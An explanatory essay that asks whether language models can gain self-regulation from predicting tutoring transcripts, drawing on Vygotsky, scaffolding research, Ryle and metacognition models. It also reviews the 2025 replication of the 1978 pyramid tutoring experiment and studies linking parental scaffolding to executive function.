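# Can Reading Tutoring Dialogues Give a Language Model Self-Regulation?

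## Scaffolding, private speech and what a language model reads

Self-regulation is the ability to monitor one's own activity and change it when it goes wrong, without an outside prompt. Developmental psychologists have long argued that children get part of this ability from adults, who help with a task, correct mistakes and gradually step back as the child takes over their part. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first by predicting text, which includes many records of people guiding others, from tutoring sessions to homework forums. It is an open question whether predicting such records can teach a model to regulate itself or only to describe self-regulation well.

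Suppose a pupil called Ana adds 47 and 38 and writes 715. She has added 7 and 8 to get 15 and 4 and 3 to get 7, then written the 7 and the 15 side by side. Her tutor asks whether two numbers under fifty could add up to more than seven hundred. Ana says no, but she can't see what went wrong, so he points at the 15 and asks how many tens are in it. "One," she says, and she carries the ten and gets 85. The tutor says nothing during the next sum, 56 plus 27. Ana writes 713, stops, mutters "too big, the ten goes over", crosses it out and writes 83.

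In the first sum, Ana adds and the tutor checks. He compares her answer with a rough estimate, finds the mistake and decides how much of it to reveal. His second hint is narrower than his first because the first was not enough. Help is called contingent when its amount and form depend on what the learner has just done. In the second sum, Ana does both the adding and the checking.

A tutoring transcript is a written record of a lesson, containing the pupil's attempts and the tutor's replies. Ana received the tutoring, since the tutor was responding to her own attempts. Anyone who reads the transcript afterwards is an observer.

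### Vygotsky and speech aloud

Ana's muttering would have interested Lev Vygotsky, the Soviet psychologist whose work of the 1920s and early 1930s underlies most later writing on the subject. Vygotsky held that control over an activity exists first between people and only later inside one of them. In *Internalization of Higher Psychological Functions*, Vygotsky (1978) wrote that every function in a child's cultural development "appears twice", first on the social level and then on the individual level. He called the passage from one to the other internalization.

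The standard illustration of internalization is pointing. A baby reaches for something too far away, and its hand stays in the air, grasping. The mother sees this and fetches the object, which gives the gesture a meaning, though so far only for her. Later the child understands the connection and starts directing the movement at her instead of the object, and the movement shrinks into true pointing. Vygotsky insisted that such changes are slow, that an activity can stay external for a long time, and that many functions never turn inward. He also admitted that psychologists knew only "the barest outline" of the process, which is a reason for caution when later writers treat internalization as a mechanism already worked out.

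Vygotsky placed a middle stage between the adult's voice and silent thought, in which children talk aloud to themselves while they work. Psychologists now call this private speech. The best-known example in *Mind in Society* (Vygotsky, 1978) comes from a colleague, R. E. Levina, who put candy out of reach in a cupboard and gave a girl of four and a half some stools and a stick. The girl talked almost throughout. She asked whether that was really the candy, proposed standing on the other stool, tried it, and said, "No, that doesn't get it. I could use the stick." Then she knocked the candy down. Because she corrected herself aloud, an experimenter could record the correction.

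Levina and Vygotsky found that children talked more as the task got harder, and that attempts to stop them either failed or made them freeze up. Young children name a drawing after they finish it, while older ones announce beforehand what they are going to draw, so speech comes to lead the action. When the experimenter left the room or ignored a request for help, the children immediately switched to talking to themselves. Vygotsky took this as a sign that they were now making to themselves the appeals they had once made to adults. The observation is consistent with that interpretation but doesn't prove it, because one kind of speech can replace another without having developed from it.

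Vygotsky's account of private speech had two rivals. Jean Piaget, who first described private speech, regarded it as a symptom of the young child's failure to take another person's point of view. The behaviorist John B. Watson thought that speech simply gets quieter until it becomes thought. Vygotsky argued against Watson that speech also changes form as it becomes internal. It loses its grammar and becomes like notes to oneself, which can leave out the topic because the thinker already knows it. Ana's "too big, the ten goes over" is already partly condensed in this way.

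Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, reviewed the later research and found broad support for the theory's link between private speech and task difficulty, and for its general account of how private speech develops. They also reported two revisions. Private speech serves other purposes besides self-regulation, such as pretend play and language practice, and adults go on using it after inner speech is in place. Liang, Tay and Dennis (2026), in *Private speech*, report that audible self-talk peaks in the preschool years and becomes much less noticeable by about seven or eight, though no particular age marks its beginning or end. Within a single task, people of any age also talk to themselves while they struggle and fall silent as they improve.

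### Scaffolding

Vygotsky's theory concerns what happens in the child. The word scaffolding came in as a description of what the adult does. It means temporary help that lets a learner do what they cannot yet do alone, and that the helper withdraws as the learner improves. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, developed the idea from sessions in which a tutor taught children aged three to five to build a wooden pyramid that was beyond them. They identified six functions that a tutor performs:

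- Recruitment: the tutor gets the child interested in the task.
- Reduction in degrees of freedom: the tutor simplifies the task so that the child has fewer things to manage at once. David Wood later recalled mothers who rested a hand over a block to hide it, so that it would not distract the child.
- Direction maintenance: the tutor keeps the child working towards the goal.
- Marking critical features: the tutor draws attention to what matters, and above all, in the gloss of Rogoff (1990), in *Apprenticeship in Thinking*, to the gap between what the child has produced and the ideal solution. Ana's tutor does this when he points at the 15.
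- Frustration control: the tutor keeps mistakes from becoming too discouraging.
- Demonstration: the tutor carries out a step in an idealized form for the child to recognize and copy.

Marking critical features lies closest to self-regulation, because a learner who can find that gap unaided has taken over the tutor's checking. But *The Metaphor of Scaffolding* (Stone, 1998) quotes a condition that Wood and his co-authors placed on all of this: "comprehension of the solution must precede production". A child has to be able to recognize a right answer before help in producing one will do any good. Even in the original theory, then, a learner can recognize right answers for some time without being able to produce them.

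Wood (2002), in *The Why? What? When? and How? of Tutoring*, a keynote lecture to reading teachers, sorted a tutor's interventions into five levels of control. The lowest is a general remark such as "I'm not sure about that", followed by a specific hint, a hint with a gesture, a choice between two options, and a demonstration of the step. A contingent tutor moves up the levels when the learner fails and down when the learner succeeds. In experiments with young children, this rule has worked better than less responsive kinds of help. Wood treated each move as a hypothesis about how much help the learner needs, which is tested by the learner's next attempt.

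The same lecture contains a real exchange similar to Ana's. Two six-year-olds had to decide whether they had 18 pence for an eraser. The boy counted a ten-pence coin as one, reached fourteen and said that they did not have enough. The girl picked up the coin, said "This is 10", and slowly counted on from there, explaining that the others were pennies. The boy then counted correctly. The next day, Wood and his colleagues gave him a range of similar tasks to do alone and found that he had mastered the idea. They had picked children who were on the verge of it, so the case is little evidence of how often this happens. The transcript shows only that the boy could copy a procedure he had just heard. The evidence that he could use it by himself had to come from the next day's tasks, which are not in the transcript.

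Textbooks now present scaffolding and Vygotsky's theory together, but later readers made the connection. According to Stone, the 1976 paper made no explicit reference to Vygotsky, and Courtney Cazden was the first to explicitly link scaffolding to his zone of proximal development, in 1979. The zone is the distance between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with help. Bruner certainly knew Vygotsky's earlier work, because he wrote the introduction to the first English translation of *Thought and Language* in 1962. Pea, who was a doctoral student in Bruner's laboratory at the time, later recalled in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (2004) that the zone became widely known to Western psychologists only with the 1978 collection.

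*The early history of the scaffolding metaphor* (Shvarts and Bakker, 2019) traced the term to Vygotsky's notebooks and the writing of his colleague Alexander Luria, contrary to Stone's claim that neither man used it. But they may have used it in a different sense. In a 1930 passage that Smagorinsky (2018) reproduced in a mailing-list message, a toddler learns to walk by holding on to beds and chairs, then outgrows this "scaffolding", which no adult designs or adjusts to the child.

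The history matters because scaffolding may be an effective way to teach children to build pyramids or do sums even if Vygotsky was wrong about where self-control comes from. Showing that tutoring works therefore doesn't show that the pupil has internalized the tutor's guidance.

### Pretraining and post-training

A language model meets a lesson like Ana's only as text, and "reading" is a loose word for what happens to it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares this with the token that does come next in the record. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the recorded token becomes a little more probable.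 For a transcript of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the quantity that training reduces is

L = − Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over every position t from 1 to T. A recorded token to which the model gave a probability of 2% adds about 3.9 to the total (in natural logarithms). At 20% it would add only about 1.6.

The formula treats the pupil's words and the tutor's alike. Ana's 715, the tutor's question, the muttering and the final 83 all count towards the total. Suppose that, just before Ana writes her first answer, the model puts most of its probability on 85, the correct answer. The penalty is large because the record has 715, and training pushes the model towards 715 in that context. This is not a malfunction, since a good predictor of tutoring transcripts should predict pupils' mistakes. But it means that pretraining feedback measures agreement with the record, not whether the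 model's arithmetic was sound.

Nobody answers the model's own output either. The procedure never adds the model's guess to the transcript, so the next prediction starts from what Ana actually wrote, and the tutor's next line is a reply to Ana. The model is an unusual observer because it has to predict both parties' lines.

Some AI researchers have proposed agents that are closer to Vygotsky's child. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that receive descriptions, advice and explanations from others while acting in an environment, and learn to generate similar guidance for themselves when the others are absent. Pretraining on transcripts skips the first stage, in which the agent receives guidance as it acts.

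Pretraining produces a base model. Most models that people use have also been through post-training, which is all the training that follows. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue with next-token prediction, but on examples they have chosen, typically of an assistant giving good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers also use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Unlike the earlier training, reinforcement learning gives the model feedback on its own output, though often only as a number. So when a commercial chatbot catches its own arithmetic mistake, it may have learned to do so in pretraining or in post-training, and we can't tell which from its behavior alone.

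Self-talk that resembles a child's can be misleading, as an experiment by Liang and colleagues shows. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model that is not a reasoning model, that it was a child of three or four, alone in a room with building blocks on the floor. Over eight runs it produced 509 utterances, which two researchers sorted into ten categories that psychologists use for children's private speech. The mix of categories correlated closely with that of Turkish children in free play (0.93), but not with the mix in an older study in which children worked towards a set goal with an adult's help (0.01). The researchers attributed this difference to the nature of the tasks. Since OpenAI had post-trained GPT-4o, the result does not isolate the effect of pretraining. More fundamentally, the model had no actual blocks to build with or adjust, so its self-talk could match a child's in content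 without regulating anything.

Suppose a base model has predicted a very large number of exchanges like Ana's. Given 56 plus 27, with no tutor in the text and no instruction to check, it writes 713. It may well be able to continue a transcript in which a tutor objects to that answer. Has this training also given it a process for checking and changing its own work?

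## Describing regulation, imitating it and having it

A base model trained to predict many exchanges like Ana's could have gained any of four abilities from them. Only the last is self-regulation, but the others can look much like it in a short sample of text.

1. Stating the rules: the model can explain how to check a sum. The test is to ask it.
2. Writing the part: the model can write a tutor or a pupil. The test is whether experienced teachers can tell its transcripts from real ones.
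3. Cued correction: the model can find and repair a mistake after a prompt such as "Wait" or "check this". The test is to show it wrong answers with the prompt attached.
4. Uncued correction: the model finds and repairs its own mistakes without a prompt, and does so because there is a mistake. The test compares what it does after its wrong answers with what it does after its right ones.

A model can pass any of the first three tests and fail the next. It may recite the rules of checking but write unconvincing pupils. It may write a convincing pupil who catches an error the model planted, but miss an error someone else made. It may also correct every wrong answer when prompted with "Wait" but never stop to check without that prompt. A learner doesn't have to pass the tests in order, though. Ana crossed out 713 unprompted, and she might not be able to state the rule she followed.

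The words "because there is a mistake" matter. Imagine three pupils who each do 200 sums and get 100 of them wrong. Ben goes back and changes 60 of his wrong answers and 2 of his right ones. Carla changes 60 of each. Dev writes "let me check" under all 200 and changes nothing. The relevant quantity is

D = P(change | wrong answer) − P(change | right answer),

which is 0.58 for Ben and zero for the other two. A teacher who looked only at the wrong answers would rate Carla as highly as Ben.

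### Knowing how and knowing that

The gap between explaining how to check and actually checking is an example of the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle argued against the view that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then applying it. He pointed out that people can also consider rules well or badly. On the view he rejected, a man about to rescue a swimmer must first think of a relevant rule, rather than a cooking recipe. If choosing that rule well required him to consider a further rule, and so on, he could never begin the rescue.

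Ryle also gave everyday examples of people having one kind of knowledge without the other. A boy who can only recite the rules of chess does not know how to play, while another may still play correctly after forgetting how to state them. Some critics have set out excellent principles of prose style but written very badly themselves.

Ryle also thought that intelligence takes more than getting things right. A clock keeps good time and a circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but for him, to be intelligent is "to regulate one's actions and not merely to be well-regulated". A skilful person is "ready to detect and correct lapses". By that standard, a model that adds without error has shown that it is accurate but not whether it can regulate itself, because it has had no lapse to correct.

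Some philosophers still regard know-how as a kind of factual knowledge. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived this view in 2001 with an argument from grammar, which *Knowing How and Being Able* (Barker, 2024) sets out. Knowing where to see a film means knowing an answer to the question of where one can see it. Likewise, they argued, knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for oneself to ride. But people can learn such facts without acquiring the skill. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, John learns that Turin is in northern Italy when Mark tells him so, but he still doesn't know how to swim after Mark tells him how he could do it.

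Stanley and Williamson replied that the learner must grasp the fact in a special way, under what they called a practical mode of presentation. Many critics find this notion obscure, and Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argued that it does not resolve the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Carlotta Pavese tried to make the notion precise by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the system can already execute. On that version, anyone with the practical grasp also has the ability. So the two sides disagree about what know-how is, but neither has to conclude that a model has it merely because the model can write "estimate first, then compare".

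Straight after discussing the clock and the seal, Ryle gave his own view that someone who acts intelligently "is thinking what he is doing while he is doing it". Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, found that Stanley's later book *Know How* misquotes this sentence, inserting words that turn it into the view Ryle was attacking. The misquotation fits an easy misreading of Ryle, that skilled people act without thinking. He denied only that the thinking is a second activity, going on before or beside the first. If he was right, a model could check its arithmetic without writing a word about checking.

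### Monitoring and control

Ryle left open what has to happen inside a system that regulates itself. Nelson and Narens (1990) offered an answer in *Metamemory*, their account of how people manage their own learning and remembering. They divided the mind's work between an object-level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which keeps a running model of how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta-level starts, continues or stops something at the object-level. In Ana's second sum, writing 713 belongs to the object-level, noticing that it is too big is monitoring, and crossing it out is control.

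Nelson and Narens defined the levels by the direction in which information flows. They did not require anyone to recite a rule before acting, so their account differs from the double activity that Ryle rejected, although the two may look similar.

Either flow can be missing. Nelson and Narens described a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. A model would be in this condition if its internal activity differed reliably between its right and wrong answers but it still gave both. Carla has the opposite problem, because she changes her answers without any information about which are wrong. Self-regulation needs both flows, connected in a loop. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an earlier version of this loop, in which a test compares the present state with the expected one, a mismatch triggers an operation, and another test determines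 whether to stop.

In cued correction, the person who supplies the prompt takes over part of the monitoring. Ana's tutor took over most of it when he pointed at the 15. A reader can gather at most from a bare "Wait" that something may be wrong somewhere. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), for example, researchers at the company Essential AI gave a partly pretrained model a small program that reverses the order of two words, and asked which input would produce a certain output. The model wrongly gave the two words in the same order as the output. When the researchers fed this answer back with "Wait," at the end, the model wrote "I think I got it wrong" and swapped the words.

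That is a real repair, and the model had to find the mistake itself. However, the researchers built their test items only from working that contained mistakes, so a model that abandoned its answer whenever it read "Wait" would have lost nothing, just as Carla loses nothing with a teacher who looks only at wrong answers.

Nelson and Narens also give a reason not to set the standard too high. In one of their experiments, college students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they recalled only 49% of the items on the later test. People's monitoring can be this poor and still determine when they stop studying. For the same reason, Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own minds as data that may be distorted and need explaining, not as a direct view of mental processes. A model's statement "I think I got it wrong" deserves the same caution.

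### Four hard cases

A coach who cannot play seems to have the knowledge without the ability. Barker examines a philosophers' example of this, in which Pat has taught skiing for twenty years and has trained medal winners in stunts he has never been able to do. When Bengson, Moffett and Wright described Pat to 190 people, 81% judged both that he knows how to do the stunts and that he is unable to do them. Barker argues that "knows how" covers two things here, because Pat knows how one does the stunts but not how he himself could do them.

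A model that can mark other people's sums may be in Pat's position. Ryle thought that performing and following a performance critically draw on the same know-how, so the marking is some evidence of ability, though he added that the critic needs less of it than the performer. But Pat may not be strong or flexible enough for the stunt, whereas a model both marks sums and does them by producing text. If it corrects a stranger's 715 and leaves its own uncorrected, bodily weakness can't explain the failure.

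Dev, a pupil, writes "let me check" but checks nothing. He has learned where the phrase goes, so his written work looks convincing. Essential AI's researchers allowed for this problem in models by counting explicit mentions of a mistake separately from correct answers, since a model can announce an error and still get the answer wrong. But they also credited a model with reflection whenever it reached the right answer after reading faulty working, even if it mentioned no error. A model that ignored the working and solved the problem afresh would get the same credit. The criterion is a reasonable measure of recovery, but it does not show that the model detected an error.

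An actor playing a careful accountant is harder to classify if his sums come out right. J. L. Austin's *Pretending* (1958) discusses the idea that pretence has a limit, beyond which a man pretending to be angry really is angry. Austin replied that even if the man bites the carpet, we may say either that he is angry or that he is pretending, and which is true depends on the other circumstances. Another of Austin's examples, which Stuart Jeffries recalls in the *Spectator*, is closer to the accountant. A thief poses as a window cleaner and actually cleans the windows while he looks over the valuables inside. It seems more natural to say that he is pretending to be a window cleaner than that he is pretending to clean the windows, since he really is cleaning them.

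Similarly, the actor playing an accountant may really be adding, or he may be reciting sums the playwright did, including the moment when he frowns and corrects a seven. The audience would see the same performance either way. A stagehand could find out which it is by changing a figure in the ledger before the show, because the actor's total will change only if he is adding.

A person might check their work only because an imagined teacher tells them to. This is roughly what Vygotsky's theory predicts for a child partway through internalization, even though it can sound like obedience. Colas and colleagues describe internalization as building internal models of other people. Ryle saw no important difference between arguing before a real court and an imagined one, because the same standards apply to the argument. The case counts as uncued correction as long as the imagined teacher objects when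 the person makes a mistake, because the person's own monitoring then triggers the objection. It does not count if somebody has to say "think of your teacher" first, or if the imagined teacher objects to every line.

### If the imitation works, is it still an imitation?

The last two cases cast doubt on whether imitating regulation differs from having it. Simulating addition produces a real sum, even though simulating a storm produces no real rain. Suppose a model, writing the part of a careful solver, puts down 713, writes that this is too large and replaces it with 83. The user receives a better answer because the model identified an error in its own output and used that information to correct it. On this view, it makes no difference that the model was playing a part, because simulating a regulator that acts on one's own output is regulating.

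Nelson and Narens give this objection some support. They required the meta-level to contain a model of the object-level, such as a "mental simulation", and cited Conant and Ashby's 1970 demonstration that a system needs such a model to steer a changing process towards a goal. So containing a simulation can't disqualify a system as a regulator. But their regulator simulates the work it controls, while the objection concerns a simulation of the regulator itself.

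One reply is that a model playing a role may regulate itself only while the role lasts. It may check its sums when writing as a careful accountant, but stop when the text resembles a hurried forum post or has no character in it at all. Ryle asked a similar question about whether a soldier who hits the bull's-eye did so by skill or luck. A skilled soldier can hit on or near the target again when the wind strengthens, the range changes or the target moves. The equivalent test for a model would vary the role, the format and the subject.

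This reply can't require correction everywhere. A surgeon may be careful in the operating theatre and careless with her taxes, and we wouldn't conclude that she only simulates care at work. It would be different if her care disappeared mid-operation because someone had removed her name badge. The reply is strongest when only the role changes and the task and its difficulty stay the same.

Unlike the surgeon, a model that predicts text may produce a mistake and its correction because the two tend to occur together in tutoring transcripts. It may write 713 because a pupil would probably slip at this point, and then correct it because a correction usually comes next. The correction depends on the error, as the definition of uncued correction requires, but the error was part of the imitation. To count as self-regulation, the process must also catch mistakes the model makes when the text calls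 for a correct answer.

A model that corrects itself while playing a character is regulating its output for as long as it plays that character. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks that playing a part rules out regulation. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model also regulates its output when it isn't playing the character.

### Function, experience and origin

All four definitions concern what a system does about its errors, not whether it experiences anything. Ana may have felt annoyed when she saw 713, but the definitions don't require that. Nelson and Narens relied heavily on people's reports of their inner states as evidence, but they defined monitoring and control by the flow of information, so a mechanism could meet their definition with or without feelings.

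Where the ability came from is also a separate question. A model might learn to correct itself from programmers' debugging notes or from reinforcement learning, and its self-regulation would be just as real as if it had learned from tutoring transcripts. Ryle wrote that what distinguishes sensible operations from silly ones is "not their parentage but their procedure". By parentage he meant a prior act of planning, not a history of learning. He did care how people learn, and contrasted drill, which produces habits, with training, which engages the pupil's own judgement. But he identified a skill by how someone handles new cases. To show that tutoring text can teach self-regulation, researchers would have to establish both that a model has it and that the model learned it from this text.

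Vygotsky held that young children have thought without language and speech without intellect, and that the two lines of development later merge. In *LLMs and the ZPD* (Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development"), Wallis (2026) proposes that text completion is a good model of the condition before they merge, which he calls "primitive thinking". Such thinking runs on practices, meaning familiar sequences of what one does next, and uses no symbols that stand for things. Wallis makes the strong claim that symbolic thinking is a cultural product that children acquire only by interacting with adults, and that a language model would have to be taught it as well.

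Wallis argues mainly from examples. An old OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, can play chess quite well, and Wallis suggests that it does this by completing a record of moves, without representing the pieces. A simulated robot vacuum cleaner gets through a maze with no map and no stated goal, by recalling what it did the last time it ended up "eating". A toddler called Amara says "duck" to her grandfather and gets a trip to the pond, well before she understands that the word refers to anything.

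These examples are a fair warning against inferring symbolic thought from competent behavior, but they are weak evidence about how large models work. The robot comes from Wallis's own unpublished simulation, and he doesn't test any current model or any reasoning model. The chess example is open to either interpretation, as he partly concedes, because a program that tracked the pieces could produce the same moves. He also mistakenly treats Nf3 and Nc6, in a standard opening, as the same knight at different times, when the first is White's and the second is Black's.

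Even if Wallis is right that completion works through practices, a model might still be able to check its work, because checking a sum is also a practice. Ryle described a boy who learns chess without hearing or reading the rules, by watching other people's moves and noticing which of his own they accept or reject. Wallis's robot also draws on memories of its own runs through the maze. A model in pretraining can learn only in the first of the boy's two ways, from what other people do, because nobody responds to its own output.

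## What being tutored adds for children

When Ana wrote 715, her tutor responded to that particular mistake. How much a model loses by not getting such responses in pretraining depends partly on how much children gain from help fitted to their own attempts. For decades educators believed the gain was large, relying heavily on an experiment with 32 children. In 2025, researchers reported repeating the experiment with 285 children and finding no benefit.

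### The pyramid experiment

David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton published the original experiment in 1978. Children had to build a pyramid from 21 wooden blocks by fitting pegs into holes to make levels of different sizes, then stacking the levels from largest to smallest. David Wood, who designed the puzzle, recalled in his 2002 lecture that he and Heather Wood had used it with more than 600 children aged three to five. New children still surprised them, for example by building from the corners outwards.

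The researchers taught eight children by each of four methods. One group saw demonstrations, and another received only spoken instructions. The tutor alternated between the two for a third group, a method called "swing". The last group received contingent help, in which the tutor followed the "contingent shift rule" by taking more control after a failure and less after a success.

If the tutor says "find the next biggest blocks" and the child picks up a small one, the tutor must then give more help under the rule, perhaps by pointing to the right block. If the child then fits that block, the tutor's next help must be less specific than pointing. The aim was a child who "never succeeds too easily nor fails too often", as the 1978 paper put it.

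Afterwards the children tried the puzzle alone, and those who had received contingent help did far better. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, puts the reported effects at between 3.25 and 5.69 standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, even the lower figure would place the average child in the contingent group above about 99.9% of a comparison group. Hendrick calls effects this large implausible.

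The small groups help explain how such numbers can arise. In a simple comparison of two groups of eight, a difference must exceed roughly one standard deviation to be statistically significant. So in an experiment this small, a measured benefit can be significant only if it is large, and published effects from small experiments tend to be exaggerated.

Wood said in 2002 that about twenty studies of scaffolding and contingent tutoring had given "pretty good confirming evidence". But according to Hendrick, only two of the later studies repeated the 1978 comparison, even in modified form, and both were small.

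### The replication

In *What it takes to tutor*, Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) carried out the first direct replication. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, rebuilt the original puzzle and procedure, and randomly assigned 285 three-year-olds to the same four methods. Hendrick adds that they used several trained tutors at 26 locations, and that the people who coded the results did not know which method each child had received.

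Contingent help made no detectable difference to how much of the pyramid the children later completed on their own, or to how efficiently and independently they worked. Worse tutoring probably doesn't explain the missing benefit, because instruction times matched those of the 1978 experiment and the tutors followed the rule about as often (68.9% of the time, against 70%). But tutors in both experiments departed from the rule about three times in ten, so neither experiment shows what perfectly contingent help would do.

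If the groups were of equal size, each had about 71 children, enough for a difference of a third of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. Hendrick also reports that a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit a benefit and no benefit, strongly favored no benefit. The replication rules out effects anywhere near as large as those of 1978, though it could have missed a benefit of a tenth of a standard deviation.

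The two experiments disagreed because the eight children in the original contingent group had attempted the task far more often than the children in the replication. The other three groups did about as well as their counterparts in 1978. Hendrick suggests that the eight may simply have been livelier or more confident, which can easily happen by chance in such a small group. Contingent tutoring leaves more of the work to the child, so it might itself have made them more active, but then it should have done the same in the replication.

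Nienke Smit, the lead author, told Hendrick that many children had stopped paying attention and that their language ability varied widely. The older three-year-olds had also done much better than the younger ones. She hypothesizes that something went wrong with sustained attention, or with joint attention, in which tutor and child focus on the same thing. Utrecht University's page about her research, *Dr. Nienke Smit*, describes a follow-up project that includes training teachers to use cues that increase joint attention and testing whether their students learn more.

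David Wood wrote to Smit that the "ecology" of infants has changed a lot, though he thought preschoolers should still be able to learn the task. But if children had changed enough to eliminate such a large effect, the other three groups should probably have changed too. Smit hypothesized that contingent help failed in the replication because the children had short attention spans, but three-year-olds presumably had short attention spans in 1978 as well.

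In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit says that scaffolding "doesn't work as well as was believed", though she does not conclude that it is useless. She says teachers had received it as a simple step-by-step plan, when much depends on timing and fine-tuning. The contingent shift rule specifies whether a tutor should give more or less help, but not how long to let a child struggle first or whether a child who hasn't started yet has failed.

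Wood had come to the same worry by 2002, when he told an audience that he once thought the question of when to step in was fairly straightforward, "but not anymore". When he and Heather Wood designed computer tutors, they could not find a good rule for timing, so they programmed the computer to help only when the learner asked. Learners then had to judge for themselves when they needed help. Research on help-seeking has generally found that children who know less are less likely to ask when they are in trouble, and less able to use the help they get. Getting good help may therefore require some of the self-monitoring that the help is supposed to build.

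### A test in classrooms

Teachers apply this idea to students of every age, so a wooden puzzle for three-year-olds tests it only narrowly. Janneke van de Pol, who co-wrote the replication, had earlier led an experiment, published in 2015, with 30 Dutch social studies teachers and 768 students aged 12 to 15. Every class did a five-lesson project on the European Union in small groups. Seventeen of the teachers also took a course in contingent teaching, in which they watched and discussed recordings of their own lessons.

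The researchers sampled conversations between teachers and groups of students and divided them into three-turn sequences in which the teacher speaks, a student replies, and the teacher speaks again. A sequence counted as contingent if the teacher took more control after a reply that showed poor understanding, or less after one that showed good understanding. The share of contingent sequences rose from about 50% to about 80% among the teachers who took the course and stayed between 30% and 40% among the others.

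Overall, more contingent teaching did not lead to better results on either test of what students had learned. But once the researchers adjusted for how hard students said they had worked, gains on the multiple-choice test were larger with help that was less contingent when teachers visited groups often, and with help that was more contingent when teachers left groups alone for longer. The researchers suggested that contingent help gives students a deeper understanding, which they can use while the teacher is elsewhere.

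That explanation fits the purpose of scaffolding, but the evidence for it is thin. The pattern did not appear in the second test, or in the multiple-choice test without the adjustment for effort. Effort may depend on the kind of help students receive, in which case adjusting for it can distort the comparison. Groups whose teachers took the course also worked alone for about ten minutes at a time instead of five. To separate this change from the change in contingency, the researchers related results to each teacher's measured contingency and each group's time alone instead of comparing trained teachers with untrained ones, which makes this part of the experiment closer to a correlational study. Its clearest positive finding about contingent help is that students liked it more.

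### Parents' help and later self-control

Both experiments measured whether children had learned a task or a subject. Vygotsky's claim is about something broader that develops over years, which researchers have mostly studied by observing parents.

Winsler, Diaz and Montero, among others, found that children's private speech changes in roughly the order Vygotsky predicted, from remarks unrelated to the task, to comments that guide it, to whispers and muttering. This supports his description of the sequence, but it is weaker evidence that adults' help drives the change, because children's language, memory and attention are all developing in the same years.

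More of the research concerns executive function, the mental skills people use to control their thoughts and actions. These include holding back a habitual response, keeping information in mind and switching between rules. In one test, the child has to point to a sad face when an experimenter says "happy" and to a happy face when the experimenter says "sad". A child who does well is overriding an impulse, which is part of self-regulation. But the score is the number of correct answers, so it does not show whether the child noticed any mistakes.

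Devine, Bignardi and Hughes (2016) ran that test in *Executive Function Mediates the Relations between Parental Behaviors and Children's Early Academic Ability*. They watched parents help three- and four-year-olds with jigsaws for five minutes, and tested 103 of the children again about a year later. Children tended to have better executive function if their parents' help was more closely adjusted to how the child was doing. Executive function statistically accounted for the link between parents' help and children's early reading and mathematics.

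*The effects of parental scaffolding on preschoolers' executive function* (Hammond, Müller and colleagues, 2012) followed 82 children from age two to four. Parents' scaffolding of a puzzle at age three predicted executive function at four. Scaffolding at age two also predicted it, but only indirectly, through the child's verbal ability at three. Parents may therefore help partly by building children's language, which children can use for many purposes, including talking themselves through a task.

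Bernier and colleagues observed 80 mothers with their children from the age of 12 months. They measured scaffolding as "autonomy support", which means encouraging the child, offering choices and following the child's pace, according to the review *Psychological Disorders and Ecological Factors Affect the Development of Executive Functions*. Autonomy support was the strongest predictor of executive function in toddlerhood among the aspects of parenting they studied, even after they controlled for the mother's education and the child's general ability. *Do children's executive functions account for associations between early autonomy-supportive parenting* found that, in 1,306 American families, mothers' autonomy support in the child's first three years predicted inhibition, patience and sustained attention in the year before kindergarten.

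Autonomy support is broader than contingency. A mother could be warm, patient and generous with choices without adjusting how much she helps after each failure or success. These larger and longer studies therefore provide more evidence about a general style of parenting than about the rule that Wood and his co-authors tested.

The same review describes a comparison by Hughes and Ensor that is more relevant to the difference between recipients and observers. Mothers' scaffolding predicted the development of executive function between ages two and four better than an account based on imitation did. If children mainly learned self-control by watching their mothers exercise it, we would expect the imitation account to predict better.

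### What else could explain the link

None of these parenting studies randomly assigned parents to help in a particular way, so something other than the help could have produced the results. The child may shape the parent's behavior, since it is easier to step back from a four-year-old who can already concentrate. Wood described a thought experiment in which a perfectly contingent tutor teaches two children, one quick and one struggling. Someone who watched only the tutor could tell which child was finding the task harder. Wood was defending contingent teaching against the charge that it makes the child passive, but his example also raises a problem for correlational research. If good help follows the child this closely, a measure of the parent's help partly reflects how easily the child handles the task.

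Following children over time partly addresses this problem. According to *Autonomy Support in Toddlerhood*, studies in several countries have found that scaffolding and autonomy support predict gains in executive function, even after controlling for background measures of the parents. Gains are harder to attribute to a child's starting level, but a child who was about to improve anyway might still prompt a parent to give better help.

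Genes are another possible explanation. Parents with better executive function tend to scaffold more effectively, and they may also pass on genes that improve their children's executive function. Scaffolding and children's self-control would then be correlated even if scaffolding had no effect. *Polygenic Scores of Executive Function Provide Limited Support for Genetic Confounding* tests for this with scores that add up many small genetic differences. It found limited support for the genetic explanation, but it examined families' socio-economic circumstances, not how parents help with puzzles.

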